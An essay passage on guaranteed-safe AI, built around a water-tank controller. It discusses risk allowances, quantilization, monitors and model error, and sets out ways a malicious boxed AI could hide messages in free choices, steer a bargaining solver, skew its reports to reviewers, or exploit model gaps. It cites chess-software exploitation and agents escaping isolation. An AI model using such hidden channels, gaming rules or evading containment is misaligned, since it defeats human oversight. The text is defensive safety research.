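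The owners can often avoid the problem by withholding the secret from the network. In Morgan's model, whoever freely chooses a visible value can't see the hidden one, and engineers can arrange the same for the network. If none of its inputs depends on s, its choices don't either. But the engineers would have to check the inputs carefully. A hospital may draw more water when a famous patient brings a large security team, and then the water level itself depends on the secret.

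### Using the whole risk allowance

If taking more risk helps the system score better on its objective, a system with a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of an overflow will probably reach that limit. The owner who set the limit may have expected the system to rarely come close to it.

If each hour has a 10% chance of no demand, using the excluded inflow of 2 at level 7 once carries a 1% risk, ten times the limit. But a controller could make this move with a probability of one in ten, once in its lifetime, and follow the table at all other times. Its total risk would then be exactly 1 in 1,000, which is within the limit. If the move saves any money, and the objective doesn't penalize overflow enough to outweigh the saving, this controller does better on average than one that never makes the move. An optimizer that finds the best permitted policy will therefore use the full risk allowance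 unless it has nothing to gain from taking more risk.

The limit also applies to one tank. If 1,000 independent tanks each use the full allowance, the chance of at least one overflow is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To keep the chance for the whole group at 1 in 1,000, the owners would have to limit each tank to about 1 in a million.

The tanks may not be independent, especially if they run the same network and serve towns with the same weather. In the extreme case, either all 1,000 tanks overflow or none do, and the chance of any overflow is only 1 in 1,000. The average number of overflows is 1 whether or not the tanks are independent.

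The same arithmetic applies to davidad's example of one catastrophe per millennium. If a system uses this full allowance evenly over time, the chance of a catastrophe in any century is about 9.5%. Ten such systems would cause one catastrophe per century on average. A society that sets such a limit therefore has to decide how many systems share it.

A limit on the total chance of harm also lets the optimizer choose when to take the risk. If power is cheapest on market day, the network may schedule its risky inflow for the hours when the street below the tank is crowded. To prevent this, the specification would have to count an overflow at those hours as worse than others.

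### How much information a free choice can carry

A choice among permitted actions can convey information to anyone who observes it. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, so a choice among n options can carry at most log₂ n bits. When the tank is at level 5 and the previous setting was 1, three inflows are permitted, so the choice can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. With three options every hour, the capacity would be about 38 bits a day.

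The real tank has somewhat less because the valve is stiff. Starting from a setting of 1, the valve can follow about 12.6 billion sequences of settings in 24 hours, which is 33.6 bits. The limits on the level rule out some of these sequences.

These figures are upper limits on what a network could send, not evidence that it is sending anything. A message would also need a recipient who could observe and interpret the choices. Such messages hardly matter for a water tank, but davidad was thinking of a malicious general-purpose AI system in a secure box. It might put harmful messages into irrelevant details of its engineering designs while proving that the designs met their safety specifications. He wanted the capacity of any such channel to people, insecure computer systems or biological synthesis to be very low, and suggested that "maybe 2 bits per day is okay", which would let the optimizer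 choose among only four options a day.

He listed five remedies, from the easiest case to the hardest:

1. Ask for an answer that is provably unique. There is then no choice that could carry a message. This works only if the specification has exactly one solution and somebody can prove it.
2. If solutions differ only in irrelevant ways, convert each to a normal form. A plan might list three interchangeable pumps in any of six orders, which gives a capacity of 2.58 bits, and sorting the list removes it. People have to define which differences are irrelevant, and a trusted program has to be able to compute the normal form.
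3. If normal forms are too hard to compute, keep the solution in the box and let users only put queries to it, such as a request for the next action. The users must prove that all equivalent solutions would give the same answers. The box must also keep them from seeing the solution itself.
4. If acceptable solutions really do behave differently, prove an upper bound on the number of distinct kinds. The base-2 logarithm of that number limits the capacity. The number has to be small, and davidad expected that it would often be too large.
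5. In the remaining cases, use entropy regularization, which trains the system to spread its choices across the acceptable solutions. A source of certified randomness, which the optimizer can't influence, would make the final draw.

For the last remedy, davidad suggested GFlowNets, neural networks that learn to sample many good solutions rather than search for the best one. He wanted to bound how far the system's behaviour departs from a kind of average over all correct behaviours, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are the same. The bound limits how much information the optimizer can convey by favouring some solutions over others.

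Suppose the reference for the tank is an equal chance of each of three inflows. A network that always picks the same inflow has a divergence of 1.58 bits from the reference. If it picks one inflow half of the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, the divergence is only 0.085 bits. Over 24 such hours this totals about 2 bits, the figure that davidad thought might be tolerable. But the reference already picks each inflow a third of the time, so this network can do little to lower the electricity bill.

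The example shows why keeping the capacity low also limits optimization. An optimizer improves on chance by selecting some options more often than others, and that same selection could carry a message. The crude three-band envelope has no capacity because it leaves nothing to optimize.

davidad admitted that he hadn't worked out all the details of the fifth remedy. He hoped to derive either a sound bound on the divergence or a statistical estimate of it. Elsewhere he predicted that enough training with a GFlowNet objective would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because it would penalize both needlessly complex solutions and heavily biased choices among equally complex ones. He wanted to fund an experiment on this by the end of 2025, but no result seems to be public. Tests on language models offer only indirect evidence: a forum summary by artkpv lists messages of up to 32 bits that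 required prior coordination, and a negative result for three-bit messages. Until somebody tests the whole arrangement, the fifth remedy is a research proposal, whereas the first four are sound wherever their assumptions hold.

### Choosing at random among the better options

The owners could also let the optimizer influence the choice of action without making it. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed doing this with quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her proposal. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, q.

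Suppose engineers have collected 1,000 pumping rules from human operators, all of which stay inside the tank's envelope. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks them by expected electricity bill and draws one of the cheapest 100 at random. Now suppose one of the rules would crack an old pipe that isn't covered by the specification or the objective. If that rule is the cheapest, an ordinary optimizer will pick it, while the quantilizer has only a 1 in 100 chance of doing so.

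More generally, write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so expected harm, on any measure that can't be negative, rises by at most the same factor. That factor is 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01. Taylor also showed that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

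If the network only ranks the rules and a small trusted program makes the draw, this bound holds even when the network ranks the most harmful rules first. Quantilization therefore doesn't have to require trusting the optimizer. It also limits the information the optimizer can send to log₂(1/q) bits per draw, because the optimizer can raise the probability of any rule by at most a factor of 1/q. With q = 1/4 and one draw a day, the limit would be 2 bits a day.

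People have to trust the base distribution instead, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from. One source is a record of operators' past actions, but it contains only actions that operators have thought of. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* calls sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model a natural way to build a quantilizer. If that model is an opaque network that imitates operators, its owners are again relying on an unverified learned system.

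A quantilizer's guarantee also weakens with repeated use. If a quantilizer with q = 1/2 draws one rule for the whole day, no rule becomes more than twice as likely as it was under the base distribution. If it draws a new inflow every hour, a harmful sequence of 24 inflows can become up to 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as likely. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

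The guarantee for overall performance also requires a limit on how good the hidden effects can be. Carey shows that without this limit, a few operators' rules might have hidden benefits large enough to offset the hidden harm of others, so that the average looks adequate. A quantilizer may then keep the harmful rules and discard the beneficial ones. In that case, only imitating the operators as they are has guaranteed performance.

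Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the real aim. In one, a hopping robot received a reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner fell over instead of moving along. The quantilizers learned from the demonstrations that scored best on the flawed reward, and they did better at the real aim than ordinary reinforcement learners on all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers were trained networks that only approximated the exact method, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply to them.

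Limiting optimization usually reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects the loss to be significant because a general limit restricts everything an agent plans and does, so it doesn't expect the added safety to justify the loss. It also discusses training agents to consider only short-term outcomes, which can prevent them from learning long schemes to exploit their rewards. That method, however, depends on how training shapes the optimizer, whereas a quantilizer with a trusted sampler works with any ranking.

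Moderate optimization may still be better than heavy optimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies systems that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest estimated reward. As the number of answers grows, true quality typically rises and then falls, because the system increasingly picks answers whose reward is overestimated. The paper offers an algorithm for finding the best stopping point, but Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can locate this point in advance for general-purpose AI. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that weaker optimization doesn't repair an unreliable reward signal. If the tank's network ranks rules by a faulty electricity meter, choosing at random among the top-ranked rules will limit the damage but won't make the ranking useful.

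### Bargaining and human review

In the Open Agency Architecture, a bargaining solver selects the final policy. The calculation could be ordinary code that people verify, with random numbers from a public source that the optimizer can't control. The parties also need a starting point for bargaining, and davidad describes one in which a randomly chosen person picks an outcome, but only from those that leave everyone at least as well off as they would be without superintelligence. A person who wanted to hurt heretics couldn't choose an outcome that did so, because it would leave the heretics worse off.

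None of this requires the optimizer to have good motives, but the solver can choose only among the policies it receives. Suppose a controller that settles at level 5 would suit both the fire service and the people living below the tank. If the optimizer submits only controllers that settle at 3 and 4, the solver will select one of those. A malicious optimizer could therefore steer the result by leaving out good candidates. The owners can reduce this danger by adding candidates from other sources, such as the existing manual controller. They also have to trust the account of what each party wants, which is difficult if an AI system helped write it.

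Human reviewers can reject a policy for reasons that nobody thought to put in the specification. They might notice, for example, that the tank's valve will turn every hour. But they can't inspect an opaque network directly, so they depend on reports about what it will do. If a trusted simulator produces the reports from the world model, the optimizer's influence remains limited to the policy it proposed. If the optimizer writes the reports itself, it can send the reviewers far more than 2 bits of information, and their approval is only as reliable as those reports.

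People are also unreliable judges of complicated material. One objection in the discussion below davidad's plan was that people evaluate formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. davidad replied that people's informal judgements of outcomes are also inconsistent, and their judgements of plans even more so. He took some hope from code review at Google, where he said at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines. He thought AI assistants could help reviewers, but reading a language model's explanation can't replace understanding the formal text, because such explanations are often untrue.

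More recently, davidad has warned that language models can shape their users' beliefs and values through encouragement and subtler discouragement. He thinks that once this has happened, it is probably too late to act as if it hadn't. He now believes that recent models are good, although he says he still encounters subtle deceptions from them every day. Reviewers who have worked with an optimizer for months may likewise approve its proposals partly because they trust it, so the owners would do better to include some reviewers who have had no contact with it.

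## Does strong optimization undermine the envelope itself?

The guarantee holds only if the world model covers whatever really happens. People who rely on a flawed model may be lucky and never reach the situations it gets wrong. With a strong optimizer, critics argue, nobody should count on that luck:

1. Every world model leaves something out or gets something wrong.
2. An optimizer steers the system towards whatever earns the most reward.
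3. Reward is often highest near the limits of the envelope, or in situations that the model wrongly treats as safe.
4. An optimized system therefore runs into the model's errors more often than a system that ignores reward.

Engineers hardly dispute that models differ from reality. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) write in *ModelPlex* that "any model we could possibly build necessarily deviates from the real world". Some deviations are harmless. For example, a model that allows for demands that never occur is merely overcautious. Deviations are dangerous when the real system can do something that the model rules out, which is called model error.

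The third step depends on the objective. An optimizer will operate at a limit if that limit reduces the reward it can get, and will stay well inside the limits if its best policy lies there. Similarly, wrongly permitted actions attract optimizers because permitting an action that a correct envelope would forbid can raise the highest available reward but cannot lower it.

### One backflow, two safe controllers

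Suppose a worn fitting sometimes lets water flow back into the tank from the town's pipes. Nobody has noticed, so the model leaves it out. Each hour, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backflow adds one unit. Demand follows the holiday pattern, with a 20% chance of no demand, 60% of 1 unit and 20% of 2.

One controller is rewarded for stored water and always requests the highest inflow on the list. The tank's level soon stays between 6 and 9, and is at 8 or 9 half the time. From either level, an hour without demand leaves the tank at 9, as the model predicts. A backflow in the same hour raises the level to 10. The controller already sets the inflow to 0 at level 9, so it can do nothing more. About one backflow in ten causes an overflow, and the chance of an overflow within a year is roughly 60%.

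A second controller aims for level 5. It moves the valve one step towards 1 when the level is 5, towards 2 when it is lower and towards 0 when it is higher. As long as the model is right, this keeps the level between 3 and 7. An overflow would take at least three backflows in hours without demand, and the chance of that within a year is below one in a million.

Both controllers take every inflow from the table, so the same proof covers both, and the fitting leaks equally often under both. The first controller is in danger because its reward keeps it operating where the error does damage. It has no information about the backflow and isn't trying to exploit it.

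A different objective would make different errors dangerous. If a controller saves electricity by always requesting the lowest listed inflow, the water is rarely near the top of the tank. But when the level is 2 and the previous setting was 1, the controller requests 1, and a single hour with a demand of 3 would empty the tank.

### How selection favours mistakes

Maier and colleagues summarize mathematical work on a similar problem, in which developers optimize a measure M that differs from their true goal G. Write ξ = M − G for the error. Now keep only the candidates whose M is in the top fraction α, and make α smaller and smaller. The result depends on which quantity has the heavier tail, meaning which produces extreme values more often:

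- If extreme values of G are more common than extreme errors, the candidates with the highest M tend to be good, and further optimization helps.
- As the error's tail gets heavier relative to G's, the link between M and G weakens towards nothing, and optimization stops being useful.
- With a still heavier tail, the top candidates owe their scores mostly to error. The true value then falls as M rises, in the worst case without limit.

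Mathematicians have proved these results for particular families of distributions, and the results concern objectives rather than safety proofs. For an envelope, they suggest asking whether policies look best in the world model because they are good or because the model is wrong about them.

Unlike a score, a proof covers every permitted policy, so a search among those policies can't invalidate it. Optimization can do damage only if there is an error to find, so defenders of envelopes put their effort into the model.

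The optimizer may also make an accurate model wrong by changing what it describes. Maier and colleagues describe recommendation systems whose suggestions gradually change what their users do, so that data collected beforehand no longer describes those users. This effect grows with the system's influence. If the optimizer kept the tank reliably full, the town might approve a new housing estate, which could raise demand to 3.

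### Soares's objection

Below davidad's plan for the Open Agency Architecture, Nate Soares of MIRI posted a summary of one part of it. His test task was to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the level of cells, though not of molecules, without any other large-scale effect. In his account, the plan works like this:

1. People build a world model with many levels, from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates.
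2. They interpret it cautiously, as a convex set of models that they hope contains something close to reality.
3. They write down a theorem about a policy. It states that the policy produces the strawberries and has no other high-level effect, with fairly high probability in every model in the set.
4. A capable but untrusted AI system searches for a policy and a proof of the theorem.

The key hope is that for any harmful policy, some model in the set shows the harm at a level people can understand. The policy then fails in that model, so nobody can prove the theorem for it. But the set can't include everything that physics allows, such as a disaster caused by random thermal motion, or every useful policy would fail too.

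Soares was only describing the plan and listed two difficulties with it. The first is that finding such a policy is essentially the task of building and aligning a general AI. The second is that whatever can find the policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem".

Strong optimization can find harmful policies that the set of models fails to expose, even though it can't make a sound proof checker accept a false proof. Suppose one harmful policy in a million looks harmless in every model in the set. Someone who proposes a single harmful policy by accident has a one-in-a-million chance of getting it through, but an AI that tries ten million harmful policies and keeps those that pass will end up with about ten.

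Making the set of distributions convex doesn't close such gaps, because if every distribution in the set gives an event a probability of 0, so does every average of them. The tank's engineers could include every pattern of demand from 0 to 2 and all their mixtures, and every distribution in the set would still give a backflow a probability of 0.

Soares thought the theorem would be worth having even if it couldn't withstand a superintelligent adversary. He also noted that the plan relies heavily on the convex sets, and that if they can play that role, there should be a much smaller example in which the only policies that satisfy the theorem optimize in some new, milder way. These policies would neither simply keep improving the result nor stop at "good enough". According to Soares, davidad agreed that this should be possible and said it was on his list of things to demonstrate. The water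 tank is not such an example, because a controller that always takes as much water as the table allows satisfies the proof without being mild.

### How davidad answers, and where he stops

davidad considered a more specific version of this worry in the same discussion. An AI system might study the world model and work out that, if this is the best theory people have, reality must differ from it in a particular way. It could then exploit the difference. He expected people to have to patch some such holes, but thought there weren't many. In his view, the known data leave most open questions in physics undecided, even for a system with far more computing power than anyone has. The optimizer would therefore have no way to work out the answers either.

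His design also limits what the optimizer can learn. The planner gets all its information from the world model, so it can't discover from experience where the model is wrong. The model also excludes anything the AI has learned that people can't understand.

These replies are reasonable for unknown physics, but most model errors are more ordinary. Any plumber could have explained the backflow to the engineers, but they didn't ask one. Withholding information from the optimizer doesn't solve the problem either, because the controller that stays near level 9 would do so even if it had trained entirely inside the faulty model.

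The defenders set an upper limit on how capable the optimizer may be. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* aims the approach at systems that could greatly help people cause large-scale harm but can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. She compares the approach to AI control, another line of research on using powerful systems without trusting them. She doesn't claim that it works above that limit, and even below it, an optimizer can still search for oversights much faster than people can.

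### Are proofs about the world and about people out of reach?

A more general criticism is that nobody can build a good enough model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof that drones will never hurt anyone would be very valuable even without advanced AI. If such proofs were remotely practical, he writes, several real examples would come to mind, but none does. Self-driving cars are his best test case because they use machine learning, lives depend on them, and companies have spent heavily on making them safe. Formal verification helps check their internal models, but those models are rough approximations, and no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

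He adds that even a perfect set of rules would need data on the world's initial state. Researchers at Google took years to map about one-millionth of a human brain, and the work produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Someone building a model to predict whether a chatbot's answer will misinform people also doesn't know whose mind to model, because the answer might end up in a political speech or in an email to anyone in the world. Even a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context.

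Some replies to Dickson's essay point out that the proposals promise less than it suggests. In a comment, Martinez Suñe objected to the claim that advocates expect a failure rate of 0%, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal for DNA synthesizers, explained that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, so the machine wouldn't have to determine which ones are dangerous. The proof would show only that the machine can't make sequences that aren't on the list. That requires a model of the machine and of possible attacks on it, but not of the human body.

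*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also proposes a way to assess a new virus. Ammann suggests modelling the contact between each viral protein and each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair could help the virus enter a cell, it can't infect anyone, whatever happens in the rest of the body. The test errs on the side of caution, since it would also reject some useful gene therapies. She admits that the test is too hard for current methods. It also covers only one danger, and Dickson had mentioned another, the direct insertion of a sequence into a cell's DNA.

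Defenders of the approach concede more where people are involved. Ammann considers it best suited to areas that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is a poor fit where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do, and she doesn't think it a promising way to build safe chatbots.

One reader asked how anyone could produce a safe overestimate of what an AI might do to a person's mind. Another suggested assuming that people can withstand any hostile message shorter than N bits. If the AI can only give a provably unique answer or decline to answer, each use conveys at most one bit, so people could use it N times. But nobody knows a good value for N, and 1,000 hostile bits in a minute may be more dangerous than the same number over a year. The AI might also send extra information through its response time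 or energy use. davidad once shared the general doubt, and criticized Stuart Russell's similar ideas on the ground that the map is not the territory. He later came to think that good enough maps are plausible if they include uncertainty that can't be expressed as a single probability.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds remained unconvinced. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification but objects to papers that claim too much for it. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called guaranteed-safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. He also complained that its advocates describe it as suited to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but as necessary for advanced AI when they argue for its importance. Ammann replies to this kind of objection that many narrow applications, such as secure software and power grids, could together reduce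 the damage that dangerous AI systems can do. This is a good reason to build those applications, but it doesn't show that anyone can put an envelope around the dangerous systems themselves.

### Allowing for the error in the model

The engineers can add backflow to the tank model, but they have to limit how often it can happen, and they need a reason to believe the limit holds. If the model allows backflow in any hour, the deletion algorithm removes all 36 states, because during a long dry spell with constant backflow the tank fills even with the valve shut.

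Suppose they install an alarm and promise to repair the fitting the first time backflow occurs in an hour without demand. The envelope then has to allow for one such hour. Until then, every possible next state must leave room for a backflow, and afterwards the tank must be in one of the original 31 states. The calculation leaves 27 states, the same ones as for a tank with an upper limit of 8 and no backflow. The envelope permits an inflow of 0 at levels 4 to 8, 1 at levels 2 to 7, 2 at levels 1 to 5, and 3 at levels 1 and 2.

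So the protection reduces usable storage by one unit. The optimizer is rewarded for stored water, so it will move to the new limit and stay near level 8. That is safe if there is never more than one backflow before the repair, but if a second one occurred, the tank would already be close to the edge again. A margin helps only if it is at least as large as the error, and the optimizer still tends to use up whatever room remains.

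### Checking the model while the system runs

The alarm could be a ModelPlex model monitor, which would go off whenever the new level is outside the range from x + u′ − 2 to x + u′. A backflow in an hour with a demand of 1 doesn't set it off, because the level ends up where an hour without demand would have left it. This is harmless because the original proof already covers an hour without demand, so the next state is still one of the 31. The monitor raises the alarm only if the backflow comes in an hour without demand, which is the only case the proof doesn't cover. If the gauge is accurate, the tank can't leave the surviving states without setting off the alarm.

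The alarm may still come too late. Under the controller that aims for level 5, the first detectable backflow raises the level to 8 at most, so the owners have time to respond. If the tank is at level 9 with the valve shut, the error is first detectable at a reading of 10, when the tank has already overflowed. Strong optimization therefore also weakens the monitor, because it keeps the system in states where the monitor can detect the error only after an accident. Engineers can restore the warning time by keeping a margin, as in the envelope with 27 states.

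If the owners go back to the original table after the alarm and leave the same optimizer in charge, it will head for level 9 again before anyone has repaired the fitting. A backup controller that lowers the level would be better.

Hatfield-Dodds likes run-time monitoring but argues that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is too strong, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks one of its conditions. But he is right that a system that needs such a monitor isn't "guaranteed" safe as most people would understand the word.

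### Learning which model is wrong

An alarm reveals that the model has failed but doesn't provide a better one. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, therefore start with several models, each with its own proof and its own monitors. At each step:

1. The learner may take an action only if every model that is still feasible permits it.
2. The system observes what happens next.
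3. A model stays feasible if it could have produced the observed change. The system drops the others.

The method assumes that some action always satisfies every feasible model. The method is safe if one of the models is correct, because that model's monitor accepts every change that really happens, so the system never drops it. Every action the learner takes must then satisfy that model's rules, even though nobody knows which model is correct.

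The tank's engineers might have two models. In one, only the residents use the tank, and demand is 0 or 1. In the other, the hospital is also connected, and demand is 1 or 2. Any inflow that is safe in both models is listed in the original table. If the hourly readings show a demand of 2, the system can drop the first model, and the envelope then permits an inflow of 3 up to level 6 instead of level 3. If they show a demand of 0, it can drop the second model, and the envelope then permits an inflow of 0 down to level 2 instead of level 4.

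Fulton and Platzer create the alternative models before the system runs, by changing a verified model and its proof together. Engineers can use data to identify a change in the equations that describe the surroundings. They then derive new control rules from the changed equations and the safety requirement, and adjust the proof to match. For the tank, they could add a backflow to the formula for the level, shorten the lists and prove the new version safe.

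In one version of the algorithm, the learner prefers actions that are likely to rule out a model, because fewer models impose fewer restrictions. Optimization then helps to correct the model, but the learner also benefits whenever a cautious model is ruled out, so it must not be able to influence the sensors. If the tank's network could get someone to empty a fire hose once, the resulting demand of 2 would rule out the residents-only model and permit larger inflows. The next dry hour could then cause an overflow.

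That overflow would be possible because neither model was right. Demand could actually be 0, 1 or 2, and the method protects the tank only if the correct model is in the collection. Ordinary data also can't rule out a model merely for being too cautious, because a model with demands from 0 to 3 can explain every reading that a model with demands from 0 to 2 can explain. The restrictions can loosen only where the models make conflicting predictions. Adding more models doesn't protect against an error that no modeler thought of, although a run-time alarm may still catch it.

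### What people still have to check

Proofs used to take most of the work in building a verified system. AI is now reducing that work, but a proof can't show that the requirements are right or that the world is described accurately. In ARIA's 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that as proof search grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Easier proofs may also lead to worse specifications. An AI system that can try many formulations until one passes may settle on one that is easy to prove, like the rule in Moon and Varshney's experiment that held only because its list of tool calls was always empty.

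ARIA is funding tools to help people with these checks. One kind would draw out knowledge that stakeholders have never written down or that is spread among several of them. Another would look for unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A third would record where each choice came from and direct reviewers to the decisions that need a person. Ammann wants such tools to let a small team supervise a much larger group of AI agents. She leaves open how much AI can safely help, since that depends on how reliable and steerable the most advanced systems remain.

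*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* rules out fully automating the world model, because mistakes or deliberate deception by the AI could then enter the model, which everything else depends on. Specialized AI systems would suggest changes, and human experts would keep the whole model open to inspection. Dickson doubts that this will speed up the modelling enough. Experts have already spent millions of hours on problems such as modelling biology, and he expects AI at the level of a human expert to add more of the same kind of effort.

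An audit of the tank would start with its numbers, such as the range of demand and the speed of the valve. But the error is in the formula x + u′ − d, which omits backflow because it includes only the water that enters through the valve and the water that people draw. To find this error, an auditor has to ask what else could move water into or out of the tank, then look at the pipes and the repair records. The optimizer's objective can help the auditor decide what to check first. If the optimizer is rewarded for stored water, the auditor should look hardest for anything that could raise the level when the tank is nearly full.

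Assumptions about isolation deserve similar suspicion. Maier and colleagues point out that controls block some of a system's highest-scoring actions, so optimization favours ways around them. They cite reasoning models that were told to beat a chess program and often exploited flaws in the game's software once they judged their opponent too strong. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had reached and attacked outside systems in July.

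Auditors also have to establish that the proof applies to the system they are auditing. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* includes the objection that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine's circuits match the ones in the proof, and that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Cryptographic signatures can tie a certificate to a particular piece of software, but the hardware that checks the signature must also be secure against tampering. In its thesis, ARIA treats the problem as unsolved and asks for ways to let a regulator or another company rely on a proof without seeing the owner's secrets. For the tank, somebody would still have to check that the installed valve, gauge and pipes match the drawing.
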